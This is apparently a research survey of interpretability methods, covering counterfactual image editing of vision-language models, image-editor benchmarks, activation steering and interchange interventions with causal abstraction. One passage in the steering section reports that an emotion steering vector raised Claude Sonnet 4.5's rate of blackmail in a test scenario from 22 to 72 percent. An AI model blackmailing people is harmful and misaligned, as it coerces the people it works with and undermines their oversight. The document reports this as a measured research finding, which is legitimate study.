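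They started with GQA, a collection of 22 million questions about photographs, and kept only yes/no questions that had a simple structure and asked about common kinds of concept. They excluded questions that involved three or more things. This left seven categories: color, material, animals, vehicles, indoor objects, spatial relations and actions. The filtering would have removed questions about a mood or an unusual relation before anyone tried to edit those features in an image.

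Next, GPT-4o rewrote each question to ask about a different concept, for example by changing "Is the chair made of wood?" to "Is the chair made of metal?". The new question served as the editing instruction. The researchers checked the rewritten questions by hand and dropped under 1 percent as too abstract to draw, such as questions that treated "bright" as a color. The earlier selection had already removed most of the difficult concepts, so this figure doesn't mean that 99 percent of visual concepts can be edited.

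The researchers then outlined the relevant region, had an image editor change it, and inspected the results. They discarded about 10 percent of the edits because they had failed or had changed something outside the region.

Finally, they kept only cases in which the model answered correctly on the original image and changed its answer on the edited one. This suits their purpose because copying activations can't restore an answer that never changed. But it removes every case in which the model ignored the edited concept. Those cases are needed to measure how often LLaVA relies on color, because an unchanged answer after a successful edit is evidence against reliance.

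Wang and colleagues tested spatial relations and actions as well as easy local concepts. Their sample of 12,647 questions included 1,950 about spatial relations and 2,995 about actions, together 39 percent of the total. They changed the spatial relation in a picture of a man to the left of a signpost, and their examples also include changing a person riding a horse into a person feeding it. This disproves the simplest version of the claim that causal testing favors easily edited concepts, which is that researchers never edit relations.

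Relational edits altered the images more. The researchers compared each original with its edited version using LLaVA's own image encoder, on a scale where 1 means identical features. Average similarity was 0.917 for color edits, 0.897 for edits to indoor objects and 0.854 for actions. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a person who feeds a horse has to stand somewhere else and hold their body differently. The lower similarity therefore doesn't show that the action edits were worse, but it means more changes could have affected the answer. Redrawing the whole image with a generator preserved much less in all three cases, with a similarity of 0.559 for actions.

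### How well image editors follow instructions

These experiments depend on what image editors can do. *ABACUS* (Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier, 2026) tested seven editors from 2025 on instructions with exact numbers, such as "add three boats" or "change four of the cows into sheep". The test contains 10,944 instructions for 3,845 photographs. The best editor, Seedream 4.0, produced the requested number 43 percent of the time.

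An editor might reach the correct number of boats by adding three and erasing one that was already there. To account for such errors, Lassoued and colleagues also calculate a score from 0 to 1 by multiplying measures of how close the count is, how many of the original objects survive and how well the background stays the same. The table gives this score for the easiest and hardest thirds of their photographs. Hard photographs are more crowded, with smaller target objects and room for more of them.

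| Editor | Exact number | Add (easy / hard) | Remove (easy / hard) | Change (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 43% | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.20 | 0.38 / 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 41% | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.31 / 0.12 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 38% | 0.51 / 0.25 | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.31 / 0.11 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 21% | 0.35 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 19% | 0.30 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.05 |
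| Step1X-Edit | 13% | 0.24 / 0.10 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.03 |
| BAGEL | 9% | 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.03 |

Every editor did best at adding objects and worst at changing one kind of object into another. The editors usually left the background intact, but more often damaged other objects of the same kind as the one being edited. For example, when asked to add a chair, an editor might paint over an existing one.

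A researcher can test whether a model uses number even if only 43 percent of edits succeed, because failed edits can be discarded. Each usable image would take between two and three attempts on average if every attempt had the same chance of success, but edits succeed more often in simple photographs. A collection of successful edits will therefore contain too few crowded scenes, and a result from it may not hold for them.

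*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 editors, including some newer ones, on 1,200 instructions of 23 kinds. Judge models chose the better image from each pair of edits, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each editor got separate ratings for how well it follows the instruction and how well it preserves everything else. For causal testing, these roughly correspond to changing the concept and avoiding side effects.

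The editor that follows instructions best can be a poor choice for an experiment, because it may also change the rest of the image. GPT Image 1.5 ranked first at following instructions (1,260) but second to last at preserving the rest of the image (846). GLM-Image had the highest rating for preservation (1,109) and the lowest for following instructions (787). Jiang and colleagues explain that some editors preserve images well because they barely edit them. Nano Banana Pro did well on both, with 1,126 for following instructions and 1,108 for preservation. By the standard Elo formula, the judge should prefer its preservation to that of GPT Image 1.5 about 82 percent of the time.

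The ratings combine all 23 kinds of edit, so we can't tell from them whether relations are harder to edit than colors. In one of the researchers' examples of a relational edit, the instruction was to put a spoon into a coffee cup. Many open-source editors only added or removed an object, while the proprietary ones handled the relation better.

*What Stays in the Picture?* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) compares five newer open editors and scores relations separately from attributes. It gave the editors long requests to add several objects to a picture, with particular attributes and positions. The requests also included revisions, such as canceling an object requested earlier. A vision-language model then checked each requirement. All five editors got relations right less often than attributes. Qwen-Image-2.1, for example, satisfied 83.6 percent of the attribute checks and 69.9 percent of the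 relation checks. No editor satisfied all the requirements of any single request.

The researchers then added an agent that works out the final request, places the objects in a sensible order and starts again if the result is wrong. With the agent, Qwen-Image-2.1 reached 93.5 percent on attributes and 88.0 percent on relations, and fully satisfied half of the requests. Much of the difficulty with relations therefore came from how the editor received its instructions. However, these tasks add new objects, while swapping two objects already in a photograph also requires the editor to fill in what was behind them.

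### Checking edits for unintended changes

In V-SEAM, Wang and colleagues inspected their edits by eye, which is slow with thousands of images. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) automated the check in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. They asked a vision-language model a question about an image and had it explain its answer. Then they edited something the explanation mentioned and asked again. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the edit replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

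Before they use an edited image, software outlines the object that was supposed to change and lines up the two versions of the picture. It marks a pixel as changed if its color or the local structure differs by more than a set amount. The check then computes

r_in = changed pixels inside the outline / all pixels inside the outline

r_out = changed pixels outside the outline / all pixels outside the outline

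and accepts the edit if r_in is above 10 percent and r_out is below 30 percent. An edit that fails gets one more attempt, which rescues about a fifth of the failures, and the researchers exclude the rest.

This check catches edits that miss their target or redraw the whole scene, but it allows many other changes. If a chair fills a tenth of a million-pixel photograph, up to 270,000 pixels outside the chair could change without the edit failing, which is more than enough to remove a telephone. Slightly warmer light across the whole room might not count as a change if no pixel shifts by more than the set amount. Inside the chair's outline, the check only requires enough change, so an edit meant to change the chair's color would pass even if it turned a gray office chair into a red armchair.

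More specialized measurements can address the last problem. Jiang and colleagues used them to produce training examples for their judge of preservation. For instructions to change a color, they compared only the lightness of pixels inside the edited region, so an edit scores well if it changes the hue but keeps the shading, and badly if it changes the shape. For changes of material, they compared depth estimates, because a wooden vase and a glass one can have the same shape but reflect light differently.

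Researchers can also check objects with ABACUS, which matches every object of the relevant kind in the original with its counterpart in the edited image. It counts an object as new only if two detectors agree. In a test on 600 edited images, its count matched the human count for 82 percent of them, while two people counting independently agreed on 92 percent. A vision-language model asked to count the objects matched the human count for 55 percent, so a researcher who relied on such a model to approve edits would often be wrong about the number. ABACUS works only for the 80 kinds of object that its detectors can recognize.

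All of these checks assume that an edit is confined to one part of the image, but making an office look less professional can't be confined that way. If the outline covers only the desks, the check by Ding and colleagues would probably reject the edit, because the lighting and the clothes change too. If the outline covers the whole picture, the check can't detect side effects, because nothing is left outside it. Their procedure avoids the problem by choosing only concrete concepts from each explanation. For example, if a model's explanation for labeling a room an office includes both its desks and its professional look, the procedure tests only the desks.

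Jiang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They couldn't use outlines for edits to the whole image, such as a new style or tone, so they had a vision-language model judge the results by comparing them. They instructed the judge to identify what the edit was meant to change and then look for differences in everything else, including mood and lighting. When the edit changes the mood itself, the judge has to decide which differences are part of that change, and another judge might decide differently.

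Part of the check can still be objective. Before editing, a researcher can list what should stay the same, such as the number of people, the furniture and the position of each object, and then use detectors to compare the original and edited pictures. This would reveal that a monitor had disappeared from the less professional office. If the researcher's definition of "professional" excludes lighting, they can also measure the brightness of both pictures and reject the edit if the brightness has changed. Researchers can also work with images that fail such a check by using graded edits, which change a concept in several small steps.

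## Testing by steering a model's activations

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. It doesn't require a concept to have clear boundaries, so a researcher can try it on diffuse concepts such as the tone of a letter. The researcher can also scale the vector by any amount to make the edit stronger or weaker.

### Building and adding a steering vector

To steer for formality, a researcher collects formal and informal texts, runs the model on each, and records the activations h at one layer. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

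v = (mean of h over formal texts) − (mean of h over informal texts)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the formal texts average (2, 5, 1) and the informal ones (2, 1, 2), then v is (0, 4, −1). While the model writes, the researcher replaces h at that layer with

h + αv

where α is the strength of the push. With α = 0.5, activations of (3, 2, 2) become (3, 4, 1.5). A negative α pushes the other way.

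*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) builds each vector from 50 texts with the concept and 50 without it. v captures every average difference between the two sets, so if the formal texts are also longer, the vector partly stands for length. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) reduces this problem by using pairs of answers to the same instruction, only one of which expresses the concept. It also uses a control vector, built by dividing the same texts into two sets at random. If the control vector produces the same effect, the effect isn't due to the concept.

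Better pairs cannot remove every side effect, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a geometric reason. On a flat sheet of paper, two lines can be at right angles, but a third can't be at right angles to both. Similarly, if a model has more concepts than a layer has numbers, some concepts' directions must overlap, and pushing along one changes others too.

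### Scoring the steered text

A strong enough push makes the model write nonsense. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, therefore scores fluency separately, because incoherent fragments related to the concept could otherwise earn a high score. Yang and colleagues have a judge model give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). They combine the scores with a harmonic mean:

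overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, so formal gibberish gets 0. A clearly formal and relevant answer with awkward phrasing gets 2 for formality, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, which gives an overall score of 1.5.

Fan and colleagues instead sort outputs into three groups. When they steered toward emojis and asked "What is machine learning?", an under-steered answer contained no emojis, a successful one explained machine learning with some emojis, and an over-steered one degenerated into a row of emojis. As α increases, the success rate rises and then falls.

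Steering often damages the text even when the intended concept appears. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, toward 50 behaviors. Its answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence across all trials, compared with about 88 when a prompt told the model how to behave. Yang and colleagues tested steered models on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusal, and found that side effects generally grew as the models expressed the concept more strongly. None of the 19 steering methods they compared expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did without also causing more side effects.

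### What success and failure show

If adding a vector v to a model's activations makes the model write more formally, then the later layers turn a change along v into more formal text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls such a vector a "control handle" but requires further evidence, such as the same effect on other kinds of input, before v can be considered a variable in the model's own computation. The steered activations may also be unlike any that the model computes without steering. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues that steering moves activations outside the set that prompts can produce.

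A model may also be able to write formally without relying on formality when it decides something else, such as whether to refuse a request. To test whether a model refuses formal requests more often, a researcher would have to steer formality and count refusals. Most steering studies only check whether the concept appears in the output. An exception is Sofroniew and colleagues' (2026) study of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) reports that steering with an emotion vector raised the rate of blackmail in one test scenario from 22 to 72 percent.

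Steering can fail even when the model uses the concept, for example because the researcher chose the wrong layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to make Gemma-2-2B complete "Big Ben is located in" with Paris. The vector had no effect at the middle layer, a common default, but at layer 22 of 26 the model continued with "the heart of Paris, France".

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that many reported steering failures occur because finding the right layer and strength takes many trials, even when a useful vector exists. They searched for both settings for 20 concepts in three models. Searching longer helps, but it doesn't make every concept steerable. Even the best settings worked less well for some concepts than for others, and they tended to work worst when a concept's direction changed from one question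 to the next (a correlation of −0.46).

The model may also recover from steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that correct themselves partway through an answer, even though the researchers are still steering every word. This happens at intermediate strengths, the ones a researcher would normally choose.

Liu shows that a direction can matter even when steering along it has almost no effect. Llama-3.1-8B answers some medical exam questions correctly most of the time but occasionally reasons to a wrong answer. A probe could partly detect these lapses. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering against them, and accuracy on 1,273 questions barely changed. The same code did change refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to be the cause. But erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions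 had almost no effect. The model evidently depends on something along this direction. It may not be information about the lapses, since about 88 percent of the direction coincides with a general difference between right and wrong answers.

### Which concepts steer

Fan and colleagues steered three small models toward 150 concepts, using 50 prompts for each. A third of the concepts were surface features, such as emojis, capital letters or bold type. Another third were mid-level behaviors, such as asking a clarifying question or including a warning. The most abstract third were personas, topics and overall styles. The table gives the share of outputs that counted as successful.

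| Model | Surface features | Mid-level behaviors | Most abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9% | 21% | 20% |

The rates are low partly because they include steering strengths that were too weak or too strong. The order was the same in all three models and didn't change when Fan and colleagues used a probe's weights as the steering vector. They suggest that a single direction captures surface features less well than abstract ones. The tasks also differ in how much text has to change, since writing in capitals affects every word, while a warning needs only one sentence.

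Bas and Novak's results only partly fit this ordering. Steering averaged 91 out of 100 for personality traits but 51 for imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, for which a prompt scored 89. These imitations require facts about a person's life, which steering does not seem to supply. Among the formatting behaviors, steering worked well for double spacing but often didn't for capital letters. The ordering also changed when Bas and Novak compared steering strengths, with style cues and stock characters such as pirates reaching higher peaks than personality traits. Concepts of a similar kind can differ too. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports a more regular response to steering for "joy" than for "lying".

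Billa found a more specific predictor, which is how directly the model's activations can be read out as the concept's own words. The last step of a language model turns the final layer's activations into a probability for each token (a word or word fragment). Billa applied this step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and counted how often the correct word came out on top. This gives a readability score from 0 to 1 for each layer. Billa then steered 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and measured how much the probability of the target word rose. Across five models, the correlation between a concept's highest readability and its largest rise was 0.86 to 0.91. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

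| Concept | Highest readability | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Continent (Europe or Asia) | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| Material (metal or wood) | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| Parity (even or odd) | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Phase (solid or liquid) | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| Sentiment (positive or negative) | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| Size (big or small) | 0.07 | 0.024 |
| Shape (round or flat) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Part of the correlation comes from concepts with almost no readability, which also barely steer. Among concepts with a readability above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two of the models but stays at 0.84 or higher in the other three. Parity is an exception because its words are moderately readable but its steering vector doesn't point toward them. More than 13,000 other tokens rank above "odd" along that vector. Sentiment steers poorly in Billa's tests, although Liu lists it among the successes of earlier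 research. But Billa measured the probability of one answer word, and a vector could make a whole text more cheerful without making the word "positive" more likely.

Gangloff's work on mathematical concepts suggests why readable concepts steer better. For each concept, Gangloff measured the cosine between the steering vector and the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.06 and 0.09 for emotions in the two models tested, but was typically only 0.01 to 0.02 for mathematical concepts. An emotion vector therefore needs 11 to 18 times the strength of the name-writing direction to promote the name equally, and a mathematical vector needs 50 to 100 times. The text becomes incoherent well below such strengths. Adding a mathematical vector made the concept's name somewhat more frequent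 in texts where the concept was already relevant, but didn't bring the concept into unrelated texts.

A different way of intervening on activations produces a different ordering. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) raised the router's scores for the experts that a concept's words usually pass through, instead of adding a vector. Of the nine concepts they tried in Qwen3-30B-A3B, religion and money steered the model strongly, law steered it weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not steer it reliably. Neither the rarity nor the distinctiveness of a concept's words explained the difference.

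Even the strong effects hardly changed the text. Routing toward religion made religious words seven times as likely as under a random control, but their total probability was only 0.8 percent. Format was the easiest thing to steer with this tool. In Python code, a colon can introduce the type of a variable. When Athmaram and colleagues sent such a colon through the experts that usually handle clock times, the share of digits in the continuation rose from 9 to 79 percent. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found surface features the hardest to steer.

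### When "A is a kind of B" becomes "A is near B"

Gangloff chose mathematics because its definitions determine which concepts include which. For example, a group is a set with an operation that obeys certain rules. An abelian group is a group in which the order of the elements being combined doesn't matter, so all abelian groups are groups, but some groups aren't abelian. Gangloff tested whether concept vectors reflect 520 such inclusions.

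The test measures how strongly texts about concept A score on B's vector, as a fraction of how strongly B's own texts score on it. If scores are relative to the average text, this fraction is

r(A → B) = (v_A · v_B) / ‖v_B‖²

Texts about abelian groups are also about groups, but many texts about groups are not about abelian ones. So r should be higher from "abelian group" to "group" than in reverse. But the numerator of the formula is the same in both directions, so the two values can differ only if the vectors differ in length. In the four models tested, r was higher in the expected direction for 54 to 59 percent of the pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The vectors did reflect how closely related two concepts are. In one model, r averaged 0.42 for concepts three steps apart in the network of definitions and 0.26 for those five steps apart. Statistics about which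 words occur in the texts reflected relatedness equally well.

Whatever is true of all groups is true of abelian groups, but not the other way around. Nearness is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two concepts includes the other. It doesn't even show that one includes the other, because unrelated concepts at the same distance scored about as high. A researcher can therefore use the "group" vector to test whether a model writes more about groups, but not whether the model relies on the fact that abelian groups are groups.

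The models nevertheless contain the missing information. Gangloff trained a probe to separate true statements from near misses, such as the claim that a certain non-abelian group is abelian. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored about 0.85 in the smaller of two models and 0.98 in the larger. Vectors built by a different method also captured some of the information. Gangloff took the activations at the name of an object in a question, averaged them over objects that belong to a concept, and subtracted the average over objects that don't. These vectors separated members from non-members with scores of 0.82 to 0.89. The usual method therefore loses the direction of the relation by averaging whole texts about a concept. Both results come from decoding, so they don't show whether the models use the information.

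### Concepts or answer probabilities?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that vectors for correctness, safety or bias may not represent these concepts. A model usually gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so a vector built from correct answers minus wrong ones may instead represent whichever answer the model already gives a high probability.

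Questions that a model tends to get wrong can help show whether a steering vector represents correctness or favors the answer the model already gives a higher probability. Suppose the model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.6 on one question and 0.3 on another. A vector that represents correctness might add 0.5 to the log-odds of the correct answer on both questions, which would raise the probabilities to 0.71 and 0.41. A vector that favors the likelier answer might instead multiply the log-odds by 1.5, which would raise the first probability to 0.65 but lower the second to 0.22.

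Yu and colleagues observed such a reversal in Gemma-3-4B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about social bias and one about safety. Steering with the same vector favored whichever answer the model had initially preferred, correct or wrong. They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to rank them by the probability the model gave each. With Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe still picked the correct answer to 78 percent of science exam questions.

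The reversal might explain a puzzling earlier result. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions about 36 behaviors, and about a third of the answers moved away from the intended behavior. If Yu and colleagues are right, the model should have initially preferred the other answer in most of these cases. Researchers could check this by sorting the cases by the model's initial preference.

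Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the individual differences behind a vector pointed in similar directions. This fits the same account, because Yu and colleagues found more consistent differences where the model's preferences were stronger. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also works better when activations with and without the concept are well separated, but Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and success in open-ended answers.

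The argument has the least direct support for open-ended text, since Yu and colleagues tested steering only on lists of answers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied 50 concepts in four models that were continuing open-ended text. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5 percent of tokens that were already most likely. Random vectors showed the same pattern. Steering thus mostly shifts probability among continuations that the context already allows. But 2.5 percent of Gemma's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens, so a concept vector can still promote many different tokens. Shafran and Geva also found that the effect depends on how well the vector matches the concept's direction in that particular context, and that a poor match can even suppress the concept.

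Billa's experiment with Big Ben is a counterexample to the broadest version of the argument, because steering made the model write Paris even though London was initially more likely. The vector for Paris promotes the same word on every question, whereas the correct or safe answer changes with the question. The argument therefore seems strongest for evaluative concepts, such as correctness and safety, that aren't tied to particular words. For these concepts, researchers should report results separately according to whether the model initially favored the intended answer.

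### Ease of testing depends on the tool

The concepts that are easy to steer in a model differ from those that are easy to edit in an image. A photograph's color is much easier to edit cleanly than its mood, but steering vectors often work well for emotions and personality traits, which are as diffuse as mood. They work poorly for capital letters, although one line of code can put a text in capitals without changing any words. Emotion steered well with vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not through expert routing in Qwen3.

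Relations are difficult to handle with either image editors or steering vectors. Image editors satisfied fewer requirements about relations than about attributes, and the usual steering vectors don't preserve which of two things includes the other.

These comparisons mix images with text, and they use different models and standards of success. A fairer test would try every concept on one list with both tools, using one model that accepts both images and text. The present evidence is still enough to reject a single ranking of concepts from easy to hard. A researcher who can't cleanly edit "professional" in a photograph may still be able to steer a model toward it, but would then need to check for different side effects.

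## Testing relations and algorithms by swapping internal states

In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives four objects, a, b, c and d, and has to compute whether (a = b) equals (c = d). The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. For the input A, A, B, C the answer is "false", because only the first pair matches. Psychologists have long used this task to study relational reasoning.

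A researcher might hypothesize that the network first checks whether a = b, then whether c = d, and then compares the two results. Editing the input is a poor test of this hypothesis, because breaking the match in the first pair also requires replacing an object.

The researcher can change the network's result for the first pair without changing the objects. They run the network on the base input A, A, B, C and on a source input D, E, F, F, whose first pair doesn't match. Then they run the base input again, but overwrite the activations that supposedly hold "a = b" with their values from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the network now compares "no match" from the source with "no match" from the base, and answers "true". The correct answer to both original inputs is "false", so the network can't have produced "true" by copying the source's answer.

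This is an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The Stanford AI Lab explains the logic with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two, then adds the third. For the base input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4, and for the source input 4, 5, 6, it is 9. Replacing the 4 with the 9 changes the algorithm's answer from 9 to 14. If copying certain activations from the source run into the base run also makes the network answer 14, this is evidence that those activations hold the sum of the first two numbers.

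An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if this agreement is complete: changing any variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the part of the network that the alignment map assigns to it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe ablation, steering and several other methods in the same terms. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report a score:

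interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score badly, because it may reach its answers by other steps.

The score requires a hypothesis that predicts the output after every swap. Making these predictions is easy for equality, because any two objects are either equal or not, but much harder for a vague concept such as "looks professional", because there is no agreed value for each photograph.

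### Finding the right part of the activations

A variable may not sit in neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). Its two neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

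and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the base input (0, 1) the neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94), and for the source input (1, 1) they hold (0.60, 1.28). Taking x₁ from the source should make the answer "true". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

The swap fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, so the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

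Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many coordinates each variable may occupy. The other coordinates hold whatever doesn't matter to the algorithm, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains.
2. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations.
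3. It runs the network on a base and a source input, rotates both sets of activations, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, rotates back and lets the later layers finish.
4. It compares the output with the algorithm's answer for the same swap and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. After many repetitions, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on new pairs of inputs.

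Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on hierarchical equality until it made no mistakes, and then searched for three different algorithms in it. These are the accuracies with 16 neurons per layer, of which the variables could occupy up to 8 coordinates:

| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a = b, and whether c = d | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
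| Whether a = b | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object a is | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first algorithm fits the first layer perfectly, but a search restricted to separate groups of neurons scored only 0.60, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the same swaps used to train the search.

Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the coordinates store the relation "a = b" or only the objects a and b. If they stored the two objects, copying them would also carry over the source's relation, because later layers could still compare the objects. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran a second search, within the "a = b" coordinates, for the identity of a. It scored 0.51, so there was no sign that the network stored a there.

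The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, so the answer depended on whether, for example, being a dog implies being a mammal. The search found a perfect match for a variable representing this relation between the words. But the second search split the coordinates into one part for each word, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words together at that point but not yet computed how they were related.

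### Who loves what

Language models also have to track relations they have just read about, such as which person likes which food. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested how models look up these relations. In the base text of one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

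The researchers copied the activations at the last word of the source text into the run on the base text. They chose the two texts so that each hypothesis about the content of these activations predicted a different answer:

| What the activations hold | Value in the source text | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the right pair | Second | Jam |
| The person in the question | Ann | Ale |
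| A pointer to the answer word | Pie | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | – | Tea |

Earlier research using short lists had mostly supported the first hypothesis. With 20 pairs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position decided the answer near the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two kinds of information. The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine models on two tasks and two of the models on eight more tasks.

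They then combined all three mechanisms in a formula to predict the probability of each answer after a swap. For Gemma-2-2B on one of the tasks, the predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every answer the same probability.

The model would answer "pie" whether the copied activations held a pointer to that word or the finished answer. To tell these apart, the researchers repeated the swap with a source text whose answer, "cod", didn't occur in the base text. If the activations held the finished answer, copying them should make the model answer "cod". This didn't happen when the researchers copied activations from the usual layer, but it did when they copied them from one layer later.

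*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied a more complex relation, between characters, containers and what each character believes the containers hold. In the stories it used, two characters each fill a container with a drink. One base story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". Its source story mentions tea first, and the correct answer is "tea". When the researchers copied the activations at the last word from the source story into the base story at one of the later layers of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases of this kind. When they copied them at an earlier range of layers, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The earlier layers therefore seem to hold the instruction "take the drink mentioned first", which the model then applies to whichever story it is reading.

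Both teams learned a great deal about relations that no single word expresses, partly because the tasks were simple enough for the researchers to list the possible algorithms in advance.

### How many swaps are enough

Eighty out of eighty sounds conclusive, but it is still a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats an interchange score as an estimate of an average over all the inputs and swaps that a claim covers. If a researcher decides on n swaps in advance, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true average lies within

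√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 80 swaps and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 0.15, so a perfect score would imply a true rate of at least 0.85. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives a better bound of about 0.955. Either bound applies only to stories like the ones sampled, and Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model had answered correctly. Shrinking the margin in the formula to 0.01 would take about 18,400 swaps.

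The formula doesn't hold if a researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which gives a wider margin that stays valid however often the researcher checks. After 80 swaps, the margin is 0.28 instead of 0.15. More refined versions make use of how little results often vary, and they needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. This does not bias the estimate if they weight each result by the swap's probability under the original claim divided by its probability under the new sampling plan. The original claim has to specify the swaps as well as the inputs, because a network may match an algorithm when few variables change at once but not when many do.

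None of this protects against a meaningless alignment map. With enough swaps, such a map can get a high score with a very small margin of error.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions in its activations. The definition of causal abstraction makes no such assumption. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that satisfies five conditions:

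- The inputs come from a list, possibly an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations still identify the input exactly. A sufficiently flexible map can use them to look up what the algorithm would compute, and after a swap it can choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's new answer. The map therefore supplies the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also checked whether they could learn one from data.

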